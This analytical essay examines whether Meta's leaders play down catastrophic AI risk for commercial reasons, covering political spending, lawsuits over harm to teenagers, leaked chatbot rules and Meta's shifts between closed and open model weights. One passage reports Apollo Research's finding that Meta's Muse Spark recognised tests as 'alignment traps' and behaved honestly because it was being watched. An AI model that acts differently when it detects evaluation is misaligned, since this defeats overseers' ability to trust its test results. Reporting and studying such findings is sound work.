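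| Meta's four super PACs | Meta | $65 million given, $25 million of it returned by the end of August 2026 |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million | $36.0 million spent on federal candidates by 11 November 2026 |
| Public First | Anthropic, at least $20 million to the affiliated non-profit; Amodei, $1 million | $26.8 million spent on federal candidates by 11 November 2026 |

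The spending totals come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a compilation of federal filings. Most of the donation figures come from *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which puts the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That sum largely leaves out Meta's committees because they concentrate on state races.

Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and Brockman is OpenAI's president. Brockman helped pay for the main campaign against strict rules, even though Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and he may disagree with Altman about the danger or think that state laws are a bad way to deal with it.

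OpenAI's staff were divided as well. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. These donors' opinions often differed from what people would have guessed from their employer's name.

Public First's money comes from interested parties too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups OpenAI, Anthropic, Andreessen, Horowitz and others together as donors who gave a total of more than $180 million to elect candidates favorable to their preferred policies, with no exception for donors who want stricter rules. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic gave to the non-profit Public First Action on the condition that its donation not be spent on elections. But Public First Action passed nearly $10 million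 to one of the super PACs in the second quarter of 2026, and restricted money from one donor can free up money from others for campaigning.

The two networks opposed each other in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, which makes AI companies report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Public First spent about $15 million to help him. He lost to another supporter of the law, so the result does not show what voters thought about AI safety.

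An early advertisement against Bores claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". It criticized the regulation without addressing the risks of AI, and many of the industry's other advertisements didn't mention AI. The Texas Tribune describes one, paid for by a branch of Leading the Future, that promoted a candidate as a "Trump conservative" and referred to technology only as a way to defeat China. Donors who want weaker rules do not have to persuade voters that AI is safe, or believe it themselves.

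AI had become unpopular, which is reason enough for a company to want its name on fewer campaigns, so Meta's refunds don't show a change of heart either. Brockman dropped plans for a second gift of $25 million, telling OpenAI's staff that the matter had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. On election night, most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future had started with about $100 million and still had just over $20 million left.

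### Two voluntary agreements

On 29 September 2026 Zuckerberg joined the heads of other technology companies at the White House to sign an accord on what President Trump calls "Super Intelligence". Anastasakos describes it as a voluntary pact that sets out safeguards and relies on companies to police themselves, though Trump called it "morally binding". Reuters reported in December that Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The signatories range from Amodei, who wants an agency that can block releases, to Huang, who wants companies to move as fast as they can.

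Meta did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that Google and the American government did not sign either, and that the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Meta's absence would look more like contempt for AI safety if Google had signed. American companies also have obvious reasons to treat an invitation from their own president differently from one issued in Paris.

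### Opposition as evidence of belief

Taken together, the positions do not line up with what the companies' leaders have said about catastrophe.

| Company | Leaders on catastrophic AI risk | SB 1047, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg thinks it manageable; LeCun called such fears preposterous | Opposed | Refused | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Nadella was not worried; Scott signed the extinction statement | Opposed | Signed | Signed |
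| Google | Hassabis warns of it; Pichai has acknowledged it | Opposed | Signed | Did not sign |
| OpenAI | Altman has warned of it since 2015, at times more mildly | Opposed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Amodei warns of it | Cautious support | Signed | Signed |

Four of the five companies opposed SB 1047, and the leaders of two of those four had warned about the dangers the bill addressed. A company's legal department would have disliked the liability whether or not its chief executive feared AI. Meta's opposition is therefore weak evidence that Zuckerberg was a skeptic, and equally weak evidence that he was privately worried and hiding it.

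OpenAI opposed a safety bill while its chief executive spoke of existential danger, which suggests that a company's political conduct can follow its commercial interest largely regardless of what its leaders believe. This makes it more plausible that Meta fights regulation for money. It also removes one reason to think Meta needed its leaders to be skeptical of AI risk, because the company could have fought the same bills with the same arguments about start-ups, China and legal uncertainty whatever they believed.

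Critics can fairly reply that Meta went further in Europe than any of its main rivals. Its interest in open weights, its trouble over copyright and its leaders' low estimate of the danger could each have contributed to its refusal to sign, but the refusal alone doesn't show which of them did. Mistral's signature counts somewhat against the open-weights explanation, and Microsoft's counts somewhat against the explanation based on leaders' views of the danger, but neither company was in Meta's position on all three.

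A company's support for a binding rule is stronger evidence of its leaders' beliefs than opposition is, because shareholders would not ordinarily ask a company to back limits on its own product. Anthropic's letter to Newsom was hedged and came after the company had won amendments, but it is still stronger evidence of Amodei's beliefs than Sherman's letter is of Zuckerberg's.

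## Advertising, companion chatbots and Meta's record on reporting harm

Many people who distrust Meta's leaders on AI are thinking of its advertising business, which it ran for well over a decade before it released Llama. They say that Meta kept quiet when its own staff found that its apps were hurting teenagers, and that it is now putting chatbots into the same apps. They see no reason why its leaders would be franker about AI than they were about Instagram. Juries and judges examined Meta's treatment of young users in 2026, so this part of the argument about motive has firmer evidence than most, but that evidence concerns harm to young users rather than the AI risks that Meta's leaders dismiss.

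### How an engaging assistant makes money

Meta earns more when people spend longer in its apps, because it can show them more ads. It also earns more when it knows more about them, because advertisers pay extra to reach likely buyers. In a hypothetical case where a chatbot keeps people in the apps 10 percent longer and what they tell it raises the average price of an ad by 5 percent, revenue rises by 15.5 percent (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155), even if the chatbot itself never shows an ad.

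A cautious assistant would bring in less advertising revenue. It might refuse to play a teenager's boyfriend, or suggest at midnight that the user go to bed. A company that charges a flat monthly subscription also wants people to enjoy its assistant, but each extra hour of conversation adds to its computing bill and brings in no extra revenue. Meta pays for computing too, but it can hope to earn the money back from advertisers. Advertising therefore adds to the incentive to make a chatbot hard to stop using.

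On 16 December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads and posts it showed them, a change it had announced on 1 October. Someone who chatted about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not target ads using conversations about religion, politics, health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, but users have to trust it to keep that promise. The change did not at first apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere, people could avoid it only by not talking to the assistant. Meta had previously guessed at people's interests mostly from what they clicked and liked, whereas in a conversation they say outright what they want.

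Meta's staff understood that design affected how much time people spent on its apps long before the company had a chatbot. *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), from New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, describes an internal presentation from May 2020 in which an arrow led from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions", and another from there to "Less Time Spent". In 2019, LeCun had assured Stuart Russell that the company had stopped using time spent as a criterion about two years earlier. The presentation casts a little doubt on that claim but doesn't quite contradict it. It was about Instagram, while LeCun may have been thinking of Facebook's feed, and people can measure time spent without telling an algorithm to maximize it. He may also have known less than he thought about how the product teams worked.

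Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a federal jury in August 2026 that the company would earn nothing from users once they put its product down (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). He last worked for Meta in 2021, so his testimony is about its social networks, not its chatbots.

### The chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots (quoted in Willison, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, 2025). The rules allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent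 than white people (Dawn, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025).

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta document leaked to Reuters* (2025). That makes it hard to blame one careless engineer. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and it revised or removed them, according to brainai-pro's *Meta’s internal AI rules let chatbots use romantic language with minors* (2025). If Meta did have a broader policy that should have overruled the examples, several departments had missed the conflict.

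The rules fit the advertising explanation only in part. A chatbot that flirts may well keep a lonely teenager in the app longer. But advertisers don't usually want to appear near racist arguments, and false medical information has no obvious commercial value. The document also set out what chatbots were allowed to do, not what Meta wanted them to do. It looks like the work of people who were reluctant to make a chatbot refuse requests, and engagement is only one of several possible reasons.

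Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School, who studies platforms' rules on speech, was puzzled that Meta would permit some of this material. She pointed out in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) that letting a user post troubling content is different from producing it. For most of its history Meta could say that its users had written the objectionable content on its platforms, but it can't say that about what its own chatbot writes.

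The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wrote to Zuckerberg. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025), he told the company to preserve its records and hand over documents, and complained that it had "made retractions only after this alarming content came to light". In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children and how they made money from engagement. The order covered Meta, but also OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

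In August 2026, a year after the leak, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that he also told the company to stop adults there from using chatbots to simulate or discuss such an interaction with a child. The chatbots were a small part of his ruling, which was mostly about Facebook and Instagram.

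### What juries and judges found

Two juries decided against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026. The first, in Santa Fe, found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children in its apps, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The jurors counted 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Their instructions were to count people under 18 in New Mexico, injured or not, who had used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would have stayed away if it had.

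The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The New Mexico verdict is more relevant to whether Meta was candid, because a company can be negligent without hiding anything.

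Biedscheid then heard a second stage of the New Mexico case without a jury. In August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the health or safety of a whole community, and ordered it to pay a further $567 million. His findings draw heavily on Meta's own research. In an internal presentation from August 2022, employees reported that 18.3 percent of the teenagers using Instagram in a given week behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 percent used it late at night, at times likely to displace sleep. In June 2019 another team found that teenagers owned 26 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children for abuse. In October 2020 an employee wrote in an internal chat that the feature suggesting people a user might know was responsible for 80 percent of the connections between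 adults and minors that broke the rules.

Meta's researchers deserve some credit for asking uncomfortable questions and writing down the answers. A company determined not to know would have stopped them. The Santa Fe jury faulted Meta for what it told the public. Unfortunately, other companies can also see from the verdict that research into their own products may be used as evidence against them, and some may do less of it.

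In a separate New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation, a jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In October a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, as Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported. This verdict is the most relevant to advertising because Meta's promise not to use certain AI conversations for ads is also a promise about data.

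### What the states alleged, and Meta's defense

The largest case was settled before a verdict. Twenty-nine states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and a trial involving four of them opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Their lawyer told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to mental health and put profits ahead of safety, while Meta defended its safety practices as best-in-class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states and several other jurisdictions. Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., said that Meta had "intentionally exploited kids for profit and then lied about it", News From The States reported. This remains an allegation, since Meta denied the claims and the settlement is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Meta Agrees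 to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General* by Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that represents families suing Meta.

Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the federal judge approved the agreement after raising concerns at a hearing about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, the rule that lets people keep conversations with their lawyers out of court. Those concerns are not a finding of misconduct.

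The payments average about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue. The changes to the apps may matter more to an advertising business, because several reduce the time teenagers can spend on the apps. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hire an independent auditor, who may take concerns directly to the attorneys general. The company may not make further false or misleading statements about its safety features.

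In its defense, Meta says that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and that it has been open about the difficulty of finding and removing bad actors. In New Mexico it argued that young people also use other companies' apps, and that the state's claims were barred by Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Biedscheid rejected the Section 230 argument because the state was challenging the platforms' design. However, he partly agreed with Meta and refused to order changes to its algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay, in part because this could infringe its free-speech rights and harm its competitive position. He also acknowledged in his findings that genes, family, neighborhood and wider social forces all affect young people's mental health.

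Meta filed notice of appeal in the Los Angeles case in July 2026, after the trial judge refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. It said it would also appeal the child-safety rulings in New Mexico, where the two awards total $942 million. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected that appeal to take "months, if not years" and wanted Meta to pay in the meantime, according to News From The States. The $25 billion penalty looks the least secure. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) cites legal experts who say Meta has a strong basis for seeking a reduction. An appeals court could cut the penalty and still uphold the jury's finding of deceit.

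### From harm to teenagers to catastrophic risk

Max Tegmark's comparison with tobacco companies fits this record much better than it fits the argument about superintelligence. Meta had internal research about a present harm, and a jury found that it had concealed some of what it knew. If Meta's engineers discovered that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, outsiders would have good reason not to rely on the company to disclose this promptly.

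Meta's record on reporting harm weakens some of Zuckerberg's assurances. His promise to keep a dangerous model closed, and his proposal to change course on biological weapons if harmful examples appear, both depend on Meta noticing bad news about its own products and acting on it, even when that is expensive. He may have been sincere, but an outside auditor would be a better safeguard than his sincerity.

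Meta also urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt limits similar to those in the settlement, and about 30 percent of the settlement money depends on their doing so and paying a similar sum between them. A company that restrains itself alone can lose users to rivals that do not, so Meta wanted the whole industry to move together. A few weeks later, in September, Zuckerberg rejected that argument for AI when he declined to support a coordinated slowdown. He could answer that the evidence of harm from social media is much stronger, or that China makes AI different. Even so, he seems more willing to accept the case for collective restraint when Meta has already had to restrain itself.

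This record is weak evidence about LeCun. He worked in a research laboratory, the accounts of who approved the chatbot rules do not name him, and the rulings concern the design of Meta's apps and what the company told the public about them. Meta had measurements of teenagers' sleep that outsiders could not see, but LeCun had no such private data on superintelligence, and he argued about it in public with people who knew the same facts he did. He could have been wrong, or biased toward his employer, without concealing any findings.

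The record is more relevant to Zuckerberg, who controls the company and is responsible for its conduct. But even clear proof that he had misled parents about Instagram would not show that he secretly fears losing control of AI. It also would not show whether superintelligence is dangerous, because that depends on how such machines would behave.

Advertising is also a poor explanation for denying the risk of extinction. It gives Meta a special reason to play down harms that come from holding people's attention or collecting their data, such as compulsive use and chatbots that flirt with children. But a closed laboratory funded by subscriptions would lose just as much as Meta if frightened governments stopped it from releasing models. Google also depends on advertising, yet Hassabis has warned about loss of control. If Kayser-Bril is right that talk of distant catastrophe distracts lawmakers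 from present harms, a company with Meta's legal troubles might have welcomed more such talk.

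## Meta's turn to closed models in 2025 and back to open ones in 2026

Open weights became less useful to Meta in 2025 and more useful again in 2026. Zuckerberg ran the company throughout, so we can compare what he said about risk at each turn with what Meta stood to gain at the time. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether commercial interests explain the dismissal of AI risk by Meta's leaders. It is imperfect because AI systems were also becoming far more capable and Meta was replacing many of the people who built its models.

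### From Llama 4 to a closed model

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with open weights, like its predecessors, and critics widely thought it a dud, according to Kahn (2026) in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. Meta later admitted that it had raised its published scores by testing special versions of the model unavailable to ordinary users. LeCun has since said that the results were "fudged a little bit", according to Buntz (2026) in *Muse Spark put Meta back in the AI race*. *Life After Llama* mentions a further allegation that the training data contained answers to some of the tests.

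Zuckerberg had justified giving Llama away partly by arguing that outsiders would improve it and make it a common standard, but they had little reason to do either with a model that disappointed them. Meta was also about to spend far more on the next one. In June 2025 it bought 49 percent of Scale AI, made Wang its chief AI officer and began offering researchers at rival laboratories pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. If the new team succeeded, publishing the weights would give its work to those rivals.

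At the end of July Zuckerberg published a post about "personal superintelligence", his name for an AI that helps each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, contrasted this with Zuckerberg's essay of a year earlier, in which he had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future".

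The timing fits the charge, since Zuckerberg called for caution nearly four months after the release of Llama 4 and about seven weeks after the Scale AI deal. Llama 4 was the best model Meta had released, so he had no dangerous model to hold back. He was also vague about the danger. Nolan cites the post's warning that AI might become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society", but keeping weights secret would do little to prevent that.

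Meta may also have closed its models out of concern for safety. Zuckerberg had told Patel in 2024 that Meta would keep a model closed if its abilities changed qualitatively, so the exception predated the turn to closed models. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and in July OpenAI took precautions against a similar risk with an agent. Zuckerberg meant to catch up with both companies, so he had good reason to reconsider what Meta would publish.

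New staff may also have changed Meta's position. Many of the researchers Meta was trying to hire worked at laboratories that kept their best models closed and talked more about misuse than Meta did. If they persuaded Zuckerberg, or if he let them write the policy, then hiring made Meta less skeptical of AI risk, whereas critics usually suppose that it makes the company more skeptical.

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, and kept the weights private. People could talk to it in Meta's app and on its website, but only selected partners could build on it. Kahn pointed out that this made it even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold. *Life After Llama* reported that developers who had built projects on Llama were concerned. Investors seem to have been happier, since Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group*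 (2026) reported that the shares jumped 6 percent. They were probably pleased to see a competitive model, and may not have cared about the weights.

Wang told Bloomberg that Meta kept Muse Spark closed for safety reasons after early training flagged elevated risks, including biological ones, according to Particle.news' summary, *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*. The summary also says Meta was pursuing paid AI products.

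Meta's own safety results do not necessarily contradict Wang, because Muse Spark could have been safe enough to offer as a closed model and still too dangerous to release with open weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) puts the model "within safe margins" in every category of severe risk that the company measured, "given its deployment context". To prevent help with biological and chemical weapons, Meta filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse, and put guardrails around the finished system. Guardrails that run on Meta's servers do not protect downloaded weights, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away. On one test, Muse Spark refused 98 percent of the requests that might have helped someone develop a biological weapon, but that figure would mean little for a copy retrained to refuse nothing.

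Meta's plans for later versions are harder to reconcile with a safety motive. In its announcement, reposted in Brand Spur's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta wrote, "we hope to open-source future versions of the model". Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Future versions would presumably be more capable and therefore more dangerous to release. The hope makes sense if Meta expected to find better ways of protecting open weights, but also if it mainly wanted a period of exclusive use of its first good model in a year.

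Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behavior, found that Meta's Muse Spark showed more awareness of being evaluated than any other model the group had observed. In its reasoning, the model often labeled the scenarios "alignment traps" and concluded that it ought to be honest because someone was testing it. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, its results don't show how it will behave afterwards. Meta published the finding and investigated it. The company found initial evidence that this awareness affected results on a small subset of its behavioral tests, but none of those tests concerned the hazards that the launch decision depended on, and Meta decided that this was no reason to delay.

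Acting on the biological risk meant keeping the weights private, which had commercial advantages, whereas acting on Apollo's finding would have meant holding back a product that Meta badly needed. A critic can see bias in how Meta treated the two cases, but its reasons for going ahead were not frivolous, and two decisions are weak evidence of bias.

### The return to open weights

By August 2026 Meta had reasons to want open models again. Nolan (2026) explains in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, while open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot were coming close to the best American ones. Nolan thought openness might set Meta apart from laboratories with closed models and give it a political argument for government support. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026)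 was more critical and called Meta's AI strategy "struggling".

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer with a single graphics card. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark and published the weights under a standard open license. The company also promised to release an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reported that this release would happen in the coming weeks.

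Meta kept the promise 66 days later, on 15 October. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), describes a model with 816 billion parameters that fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. The PyTorch project, which makes widely used tools for building AI models, identifies it as version 1.2 in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). The license has "limited commercial terms", which Meta says allow many developers to use the model for free.

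By that time Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Meta had released version 1.3 on 2 September without deciding whether to publish its weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Three days before the open release, Meta also launched Muse Wonder, its most capable series, which developers can use only through Meta's own interface and coding tool (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

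| Model | Released | Weights | Meta's most capable released model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Open | Yes |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open | No |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Closed, with no decision about later | Yes |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed | Yes |
| Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | 15 October 2026 | Open | No |

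Since Llama 4, Meta has opened only models it had already surpassed with newer ones. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, wrote on 12 October that the company's record "splits by size", with a small model open and the flagship closed. Muse Spark Open is very large, so age now describes the pattern better than size does.

Wang more or less confirmed this in October. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that he said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. He also expected open models to dominate the industry and wanted that work to stay centered in the United States.

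European law gives Meta another, smaller incentive to open its models. The AI Act exempts developers of genuinely open models from some documentation requirements, but not when a model poses systemic risk, the law's term for large-scale dangers. The exemption could help Meta with Glimmer, but it would help much less with a model as powerful as Muse Spark Open. A model whose license has commercial restrictions might not qualify at all.

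### Whether talk of risk followed Meta's interests

The strongest evidence for the charge is that Meta's leaders gave different explanations for the closed period. In the spring Wang said the model had shown elevated risks, and eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) also says Meta had cited safety. In the August essay Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume releasing some open models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which made the pause sound like the result of a reorganization. If safety had been the obstacle, he would naturally have explained how Meta had overcome it. Both reasons could be true, but Meta stressed safety while it was withholding the weights and said little about it when it announced their release.

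Meta also published a more advanced version of a model whose first version it had considered too risky to open. In October, Meta said that Muse Spark Open had undergone additional safety training and met the thresholds for severe risks in the company's framework. But anyone with the weights can try to undo safety training. Meta also released the weights while still promising a full evaluation report "soon", and it could not take the model back if the report revealed a problem.

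Zuckerberg's tone is also hard to explain by the evidence alone. In July 2025, when he had nothing dangerous of his own to release, he warned of novel safety concerns. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that by August 2026 AI models had hacked other companies at least three times, and that one of those models was Meta's. Yet in the essay he published days later, Zuckerberg expressed surprise that people developing AI were so filled with doom. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. Someone responding only to evidence of danger would probably have become more worried over that year.

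Zuckerberg's policy changed less than his tone. In 2025 he said that Meta would be careful about what it opened, and in 2026 Meta opened a small model and an older large one, but not its best. The essay promised only "some" open models and acknowledged that releasing capable models carries risks. Zuckerberg never said that open release was generally dangerous, though he could have when he had a closed model to promote. He also didn't go back to saying that it was always safe.

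Releasing Muse Spark could also have become safer between April and October. A published model adds less harm when people can already download similar ones. If Chinese laboratories had released comparable models in the meantime, Muse Spark would have given criminals little that was new, and a careful company could honestly have changed its mind. A delay also gives researchers time to find problems. Both are good reasons to publish old models and hold back new ones.

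A company that cared only about money would follow almost the same schedule. It would charge for its best model while customers would pay for it, then give it away once it had something better to sell. In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that publishing models did not undercut Meta's revenue. That argument is weaker now that Meta charges for models, and the company has kept its most valuable ones closed. Concern for safety and concern for profit would lead to different decisions about an old model that turned out to be dangerous or a new one that was plainly harmless, but Meta has not yet faced either choice in public.

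The two turns are therefore fairly good evidence that commercial interest affects when Meta's leaders talk about risk and which risks they emphasize, but weaker evidence about what Zuckerberg believes. If he were simply insincere, he would have had no need to leave himself an exception in 2024, before closing models was profitable, or to keep admitting in 2026 that open release has dangers. Motivated reasoning explains the record better, because people can notice a danger more readily when caution suits their interests.

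Zuckerberg's accusations against rivals fit this pattern. His essay attacked laboratories that keep powerful models for themselves, and Kitson notes that Zuckerberg made a similar point on the Sources podcast shortly before Meta kept Muse Wonder closed. This is not quite hypocrisy, because he was objecting to laboratories that withhold a model from the public altogether, and people can use Muse Wonder even though they can't download it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell access to powerful closed models. If Meta's security reasons for closing Muse Wonder are respectable, their reasons for closing their models presumably are too.

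### The proposals in the August essay

The essay of 10 August followed an opinion piece on the same themes that Zuckerberg had published in the Wall Street Journal in July. He also gave interviews to selected outlets, and Nolan called all of this a "coordinated media blitz". At the time, policymakers were debating how much control they should have over powerful models.

The essay's account of safety depends heavily on Meta's product. Because people's values conflict, Zuckerberg rejects the idea of making one superintelligence that is good for everyone and prefers many personal agents that check one another. He reasons that people will adopt only agents they trust, so once billions of people use and scrutinize them, developers will have solved the problem of making AI serve individuals. In Platformer, Newton replied that Zuckerberg does not explain how this would deal with an irreversible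 harm, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton also found it convenient that the safest possible world, in Zuckerberg's account, is one in which Meta can carry out its plans unimpeded.

Some of Zuckerberg's critics agreed with him about openness. Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, called him "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but said he was right about open-source AI. Lane argued that if AI can break into voting or benefits systems, people need shared access to AI that can protect them. He added that only Meta would benefit if everybody used models designed by Meta, and he hoped for as much competition as possible. Masnick, writing in Techdirt, also warmly supported Zuckerberg's argument despite his reservations about him.

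Anthropic does not support banning open-weight models, according to eWeek, although it wants stronger safety testing for the more capable ones. This position is somewhat against its commercial interest, because a ban would remove competitors that give away what Anthropic sells. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, questioned Meta's belief that it or anyone else could control something exponentially smarter than people, and called on governments to arrange a pause.

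| Proposal | What Meta would gain | Support from people without that gain | What Meta offers or gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build data centers and power plants faster | Quicker growth in computing power, for its own use and perhaps to rent out | Hard to find locally: voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026 | A $1 billion fund for communities that host its American data centers |
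| Keep export controls on advanced chips | Slower Chinese competitors, including makers of open models | American governments, which have restricted these exports since 2022 on national-security grounds | Nothing |
| Loosen restrictions on training data | A stronger position against the writers and artists suing it | A federal judge ruled for Meta on the copying of books for training, but he was applying the law, not recommending a looser one | Nothing |
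| Protect distillation | Freedom to learn from the outputs of models ahead of its own | Little in Washington, where OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for help against it | Protection for its own models against rivals who distill them |
| Avoid restrictions on open models, including foreign ones | Freedom to publish its own | Masnick, Lane and, with conditions, Anthropic | Exclusion of Chinese competitors; some control over releases, which its board would review |

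Newton's judgment that the proposals match Meta's interests is easy to confirm for the first four rows. But any large American AI company would gain from faster construction, and most would gain from slower Chinese competitors. Someone at Anthropic or OpenAI might have made the same proposals, so they are weak evidence about Meta in particular.

Distillation is more revealing because it hurts leading laboratories, whose outputs others train on, and helps companies that are behind. Zuckerberg defended it on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta did not follow this principle in 2023, when its Llama 2 license barred people from using the model to improve a competing language model. The company relaxed that rule in 2024, before it had fallen so far behind. This makes the principle look less like a recent invention, though Zuckerberg now has much more to gain from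 it.

Newton's list also leaves out proposals that would benefit Meta less. In the essay, Zuckerberg calls for tighter control over the physical materials a bioterrorist would need and quicker approval of new treatments. He also wants AI companies to lend engineers to the government to help secure critical infrastructure, which would cost Meta money.

Newton has a conflict of interest in the dispute over distillation. His fiancé, as he discloses, works at Anthropic, which in 2026 accused DeepSeek of distilling its models and has lobbied against the practice. Newton's objection that legal protection for distillation would let Meta benefit from the leading laboratories' innovations is also Anthropic's complaint. Readers can compare the proposals with Meta's business without trusting him. His view that Zuckerberg misunderstands the danger of AI depends more on his judgment, so the conflict matters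 more there.

In his 2024 essay on open source, Zuckerberg explained at length how giving models away would help Meta. In 2026 he presented his policies as good for individuals and the country, and did not discuss what Meta would gain from them. His conflict of interest needs no disclosure, since everybody knows he runs Meta. But if he was less candid about commercial motives than two years earlier, that is a small point in the critics' favor.

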